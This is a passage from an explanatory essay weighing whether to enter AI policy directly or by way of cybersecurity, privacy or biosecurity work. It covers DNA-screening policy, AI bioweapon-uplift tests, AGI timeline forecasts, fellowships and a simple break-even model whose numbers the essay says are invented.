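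One of biosecurity's main policies, a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, came from an executive order on AI. Companies that make custom DNA can screen their customers and check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism. In the 2023 order, President Biden told the Office of Science and Technology Policy to write the framework, which applied to buyers of synthetic DNA who receive federal research money. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan called for screening again that July. Someone who had worked on the framework would have dealt with the same White House office that helped write the AI plan.

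Experience overseeing dual-use research is also relevant to AI policy. Such research has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause harm, as when scientists study what makes a virus spread more easily. Reviewers decide which projects need extra scrutiny, what precautions to require and sometimes whether to limit publication. AI companies and regulators face similar choices about dangerous models. But the government enforces much of its oversight of dual-use research through conditions on research grants, and private investors pay for most advanced AI. A biosecurity specialist would have to learn which powers the government has over a company that doesn't need government funding.

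Biosecurity and AI policy overlap most in tests of whether AI helps people make biological weapons. In a common design, some participants plan or carry out a task with an AI model and others do it with only the internet, and experts compare the results. RAND, a policy research organisation, found no significant difference between the two groups in a 2024 test of attack planning. That result is weak evidence about today's much stronger models. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help. Biosecurity specialists can judge whether a test measures the steps that actually stop people, which many AI specialists can't. They would still need to learn about AI's other risks, chips, model training and how companies decide to release a model.

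#### Whether the move to AI is easy

The summer speaker's claim that people can "fairly easily pivot between AI & biosecurity" is plausible for someone at a think tank or White House office that covers both subjects. They could work on AI-related biological risks first, then move to broader AI work, and the same colleagues could vouch for them throughout.

Moving "fairly easily" into AI policy is much less plausible for someone who inspects laboratories or plans vaccine stockpiles. They would lack AI knowledge and might rarely meet anyone who works on AI. The speaker also gave no examples and didn't say how long a move takes. It might take an experienced policy researcher a few months and a junior official several years.

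Jason Matheny worked on biosecurity long before founding CSET. His career supports the claim that people can move from biosecurity into AI policy, but he spent years in senior national security work in between.

Of the three fields, biosecurity may have had the largest cuts in federal jobs. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC and the National Institutes of Health, announced plans to shrink from 82,000 full-time employees to 62,000. Only a small share of those jobs concerned biosecurity, and court rulings and rehiring later changed some of the cuts. But the department is the largest federal employer in public health, so an applicant hoping to start there should check that it is hiring junior staff before relying on this route.

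### The fields side by side

| | Cybersecurity | Privacy | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared institutions | NIST, CISA, National Cyber Director, some state offices | FTC, state legislatures and attorneys general | White House offices; Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security |
| What carries over | Disclosure, incident reporting, security testing, standards | Impact assessments, automated-decision rules, state lawmaking | Dual-use oversight, DNA screening, tests of weapons risk |
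| What a newcomer lacks | Model training and evaluation, chip policy | Frontier models, computing thresholds, national security | AI risks outside biology, chips, company regulation |
| Example of a move | Buchanan, as an established scholar | Rotenberg, after about 25 years | Matheny, through senior national security work |
| Hiring | CISA much smaller; some state jobs combine both subjects | Smaller corporate teams and FTC; states more promising | Deep cuts planned at the health department in 2025 |
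| Closeness to frontier AI policy | High | Low for compliance jobs, moderate for state policy | High on weapons risk, otherwise low |

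## The case for going straight into AI roles

Even in cybersecurity, the field that overlaps most with AI policy, a newcomer may spend much of the week on work unrelated to AI. Supporters of direct entry think losing this time matters more now, because the most important decisions about AI may be only a few years away. They also argue that employers value knowledge of AI above general policy experience, that fellowships let people enter AI policy without an earlier policy job, and that many people who start in another field never leave it.

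### How much time is left

People who expect AI to transform the world soon reject an assumption behind most career advice, that people work for 30 years or more and so a few slow years at the start matter little. On one such view, AI may be able to do all of AI research within one to four years, and people in AI policy could achieve most of what they ever will in a few short periods before then. If so, a six-year doctorate would be a serious mistake, and two years working on hospital data security might be one too.

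Supporters add that newcomers can catch up fast. Many problems in AI policy are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and a focused person can read nearly everything on some of them in a few months. Some people have reportedly gone from knowing very little to being a top expert in a niche within 12 months. But these examples, like the stories of people who moved from other fields, are successes that people happened to remember, and an expert in a niche still needs someone in government to want their advice.

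80,000 Hours was more cautious in November 2025. It wrote that some career capital is often still worth building, except for people who are highly confident of very short AI timelines, such as those who think artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is fairly likely to arrive by 2027. It reasoned that the field is small, demand for capable people is growing, and few people know both the technology and policy. But it also said in the same note that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy, which helps the case for direct entry.

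When 80,000 Hours wrote this, 2027 was one to two years away. An equally short forecast today would point to about 2028, and some well-known people in AI now expect very powerful systems around then. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if current trends held for only another year or two. In August, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thought superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's summary of an interview. Qureshi (2026) reports that Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, argued in May that AI could take over AI research within a few years.

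Some recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster writes that one prediction from mid-January already looked clearly too conservative by early March. It was about how long a software task AI could complete half the time.

The short-timelines exception therefore applies to more people than it did in 2025, but only if they are confident in their short forecasts. Amodei, Irving and Todd are talking about different milestones, and all three work in or around a field that takes fast progress seriously. Irving is most uncertain about whether AI will remain much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at tasks that need judgement and long-term planning.

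For people who expect the key decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours suggests a short or part-time master's degree instead of a law degree or doctorate, a fellowship such as Horizon or TechCongress, or a congressional staff job. The staff job may involve little AI work at first, but promotion can be quick.

A very short timeline to AGI can also weaken the case for both routes. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, so a graduate who starts in 2027 could arrive too late to affect any law that matters. The White House can act within hours, but it rarely hires beginners. Qureshi notes that a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage. A senior cybersecurity official who expects AGI in 2028 has a strong reason to move to AI now, but a graduate with the same forecast might do more good by preparing for the possibility that it is wrong.

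Entering AI policy too early is an easier mistake to correct than preparing for too long. Someone who enters directly can still take a master's degree or a broader job if AI progress stalls, but someone who planned on ten years of preparation and finds that only three are left can't get the time back.

### Two readings of COVID-19

Both sides cite the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. 80,000 Hours uses it to show the value of specialists who were ready before the crisis. People who favour moving fast reply that some of those who mattered most in March 2020 had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted quickly.

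Both experienced people and newcomers worked on the US response to the pandemic in 2020. Carter Mecher, a doctor at the Department of Veterans Affairs, had helped write the Bush administration's pandemic plans, and early that year he was pressing officials to act. Jared Kushner, a White House adviser with no background in public health, helped lead the search for medical supplies. But people with influence in a crisis don't always use it well, and critics complained that inexperienced volunteers on Kushner's team slowed the work.

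Mecher and Kushner already had government jobs in March 2020. Their examples are a reason not to wait for an AI crisis before entering policy, but they don't show where to start. An AI researcher at a think tank would understand the technology but might not be able to influence the government's response, while a cybersecurity official at the White House might have that influence but need to learn about AI quickly.

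### Whether knowledge of AI counts for more

Supporters of direct entry can also cite 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, which often rates demonstrated knowledge of AI above a generic policy background. It refers to jobs in industry, technical research and other AI-relevant fields.

This evidence supports spending two years as an engineer at an AI company more than spending them as a junior analyst at an AI think tank. It is also weak evidence against a cybersecurity background that includes protecting AI models, since that background isn't generic. The same review also lists earlier government or political experience as useful.

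80,000 Hours says applicants for policy jobs don't need to be leading AI researchers and only have to show credible familiarity with AI, for which courses and fellowships count. One course it recommends, from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, takes six days full time. It won't make anyone an expert, but a staffer in an adjacent field could take it during a holiday. Someone at an AI think tank can't learn how a committee works from a short course.

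A full-time AI job still gives people far more time to learn about AI. Someone who studies it for 40 hours a week covers as much in three months as someone who reads for five hours a week after work does in nearly two years. By then, some of what the part-time reader learned first will be out of date.

Miles Brundage (2024), who then managed a policy research team at OpenAI, says the most important technical skill is an intuitive sense of what current systems can do, which comes from experimenting with them a lot. Anyone can do that at home, but Brundage also says that companies know more than outsiders about the latest technology, and governments know more about which policies are feasible. Going straight into an AI role therefore brings the largest advantage in knowledge when the job is inside an AI company or a government office that works on AI.

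### Fellowships and competition for junior posts

A fellowship can take someone with no policy experience into an AI role in about a year. The Horizon Fellowship took applications for its 2027 cohort until 30 August 2026, according to Rutgers University (2026). Horizon says it values attitude, abilities and knowledge more than formal credentials, and *2026 Horizon Fellowship* lists engineers, data scientists, historians, lawyers and doctors among the people it has helped. Fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, so they can keep their jobs during training. Their placements start by the summer.

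The programme has few places, and not all of them are in AI. Opportunity Desk reports a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni, and Horizon reported more than 85 a year earlier. Both numbers are rounded, but they suggest that the programme adds a few dozen people a year at most. Estimating an applicant's odds would also require the number of applications.

Other fellowships suit narrower groups. TechCongress recruits technologists, and 80,000 Hours notes that many policy fellowships require an advanced degree. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, runs the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, in which fellows spend three months in London on a research project of their choice. GovAI welcomes early-career applicants and experienced people from adjacent fields. Fellows leave with research and contacts but would still have to find a job in Washington.

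Horizon's quickest option, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, favours people who took another policy job first. It places people in executive branch offices as soon as possible, but it is for those who already have government or policy experience, according to Binghamton University. An official with two years in cybersecurity policy could have applied in July 2026, while a new graduate would have had to use the ordinary fellowship and wait until 2027.

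Competition for junior AI posts may be a bigger obstacle than the entry rules. In 2024, Brundage had the impression that AI policy had too many junior researchers who needed supervision and too few senior ones who could lead projects and mentor others. Brundage thought the world needed a larger field, and used "too many" to mean that each job had many applicants. The imbalance probably arose because the field was young and senior people take years to train.

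Brundage called this impression anecdotal and guessed that nobody had looked carefully at the data. There still seem to be no better figures. The federal cuts of 2025 probably made junior government posts harder to get, but in November of that year 80,000 Hours wrote that demand for capable people was growing rapidly. Both can be true if employers mostly want people who need little training.

If Brundage is right, a few years in an adjacent field could help, because someone who has already learned to write memos and meet deadlines needs less supervision. Those years would not fix the shortage of senior researchers, since working on privacy bills doesn't teach anyone to run an AI research project. Brundage advises newcomers to apply anyway, because applying takes only time, and to get experience wherever they can in the meantime.

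### Losing sight of AI, or of policy

80,000 Hours warns that people in policy can accidentally limit their options by becoming too associated with one set of issues. Someone who takes a biosecurity job as a way into AI may become known as a biosecurity person. Colleagues then bring them questions about laboratories, and employers with an AI vacancy don't think of them. After four years, a promotion in biosecurity may look better than a junior job in AI. Direct entry avoids this problem, because being known for AI does little harm to someone who wants to work on it.

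People who start in AI can lose touch with policy instead. A researcher could spend three years on how to govern superintelligence and still not know what a committee lawyer needs before a vote. Brundage finds many AI policy papers unhelpful because of their timing. Some come so early that they are too abstract for any particular decision-maker to use, and others come after the decision. 80,000 Hours thinks that in government, getting the details right and drafting language that holds up is often a bigger bottleneck than having good ideas.

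This criticism applies mainly to research jobs, and hardly at all to testing models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or drafting an AI bill. Not all early work is wasted either, since Brundage acknowledges that a paper of no use to one reader may help another. But a newcomer with an AI research offer should ask who used the organisation's last few papers, and for what decisions.

### A break-even calculation

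A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose the key decisions about AI are *T* years away, and useful AI work counts equally in every year until then. A direct entrant needs *r* years to begin useful AI work and has a probability *q* of getting there. The expected yield is:

*q*(*T* − *r*)

A person on the adjacent route needs *a* years and has a probability *p* of getting there. Career capital makes each of their years of AI work *m* times as valuable as a direct entrant's, so their expected yield is:

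*p* · *m*(*T* − *a*)

If *T* is greater than *a*, the adjacent route does better when *p* · *m* is greater than *q*(*T* − *r*) / (*T* − *a*). The table shows that threshold when a direct entrant needs one year (*r* = 1). The adjacent route takes two years in the middle columns and three in the last, which is how long the graduate who began at a biosecurity think tank took to start covering AI in Congress.

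| Years until key decisions | Two years, direct entry certain (*q* = 1) | Two years, direct entry has even odds (*q* = 0.5) | Three years, direct entry certain (*q* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | No value is high enough |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.125 | 0.56 | 1.29 |

In the four-year row, direct entry is certain and the adjacent route takes two years. If half of those who start in an adjacent field reach AI work, each of their years in AI must be worth more than three of a direct entrant's for the adjacent route to come out ahead. If only one in ten gets there, each year must be worth more than 15. With ten years to go, the extra year of preparation matters much less, and the result depends mostly on *p*, *q* and *m*.

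The chance of direct entry, *q*, matters as much as the timeline. Halving *q* halves every threshold, so an applicant with a firm offer from an AI employer should reason differently from one still applying. Brundage's impression of the job market suggests that *q* is well below 1 for many beginners.

Most people are unsure of *T*. If three years and ten years are equally likely, direct entry with *q* = 1 gives an average of 5.5 years of AI work, and the two-year adjacent route gives 4.5 before multiplying by *p* · *m*. The threshold is then about 1.22, which is much closer to the ten-year figure because the longer scenario contains more years of work. But if the decisions come in three years, fewer people will have had time to enter the field, and each person's work may count for more.

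The model also leaves out the value of the adjacent work. Suppose a year of biosecurity work is worth a quarter of a direct entrant's year in AI policy. With four years to go, a two-year route and even odds of moving, the biosecurity work adds 0.75 to the adjacent route's total. The first two years add 0.5, and the last two add an average of 0.25 because half of the people stay in biosecurity. The threshold falls from 1.5 to 1.125. Someone who values biosecurity as highly as AI would have no reason to treat staying there as a failure.

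The model leaves out the career capital that direct entrants also gain. Those who fail at first can apply again or take an adjacent job. Decisions may also continue past any fixed date. Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in which countries slow AI development with tradable limits on computing power, then pause it in the mid-2030s. Officials would have to run and revise those limits for years, so people who arrived late could still be useful.

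### Combining the two routes

People can combine the two routes more easily than in the model, because they can work on AI before it becomes their job. Brundage says someone employed outside AI policy can probably publish on it, and recommends short pieces, such as book reviews and comments on recent papers, alongside formal research. Short pieces bring feedback sooner and are easier to finish while a decision is still open.

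Dean Ball recalls in *Hyperdimensional* that he began thinking seriously about AI while working at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, in a job that did not focus on AI. Ball later became the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Work* (2025), an analyst describes getting into AI policy by writing about it and sending the writing to many people until one offered a job. The analyst worries that this career is not a template worth following, and many others have surely sent out articles without getting an offer.

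The writing should resemble the work the next employer needs. In *How to make the most of your summer in DC*, Jarom Gordon of Horizon (2026) calls policy memos the closest thing to a universal currency in policy, and suggests writing one in free time if the job offers no chance to. He adds that think tanks often expect a policy brief or blog post, while in Congress a good letter to a constituent helps more than a ten-page research paper. A privacy staffer who wants to join a committee's AI team could write two pages on how an existing privacy bill would affect AI developers, and ask a committee staffer to criticise it.

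People can also keep applying for AI posts while they work in another field. If each yearly application had an independent 20% chance of success, three applications would give a 49% chance of at least one offer. Real applications are not independent, because the same weakness can cause all three to fail, but new experience and published work should improve the later ones. Horizon's Career Accelerator is part-time and remote, so applicants can take part without leaving their jobs.

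Some adjacent jobs make it easier than others to move into AI policy. Someone whose cybersecurity job already includes AI incidents will have AI work to show without writing in the evenings. Brundage notes that publishing is harder for people who work in government or at a company, because readers may mistake a personal article for the employer's official position. Anyone who plans to make the move by writing should ask about the rules on outside publication before accepting the job.
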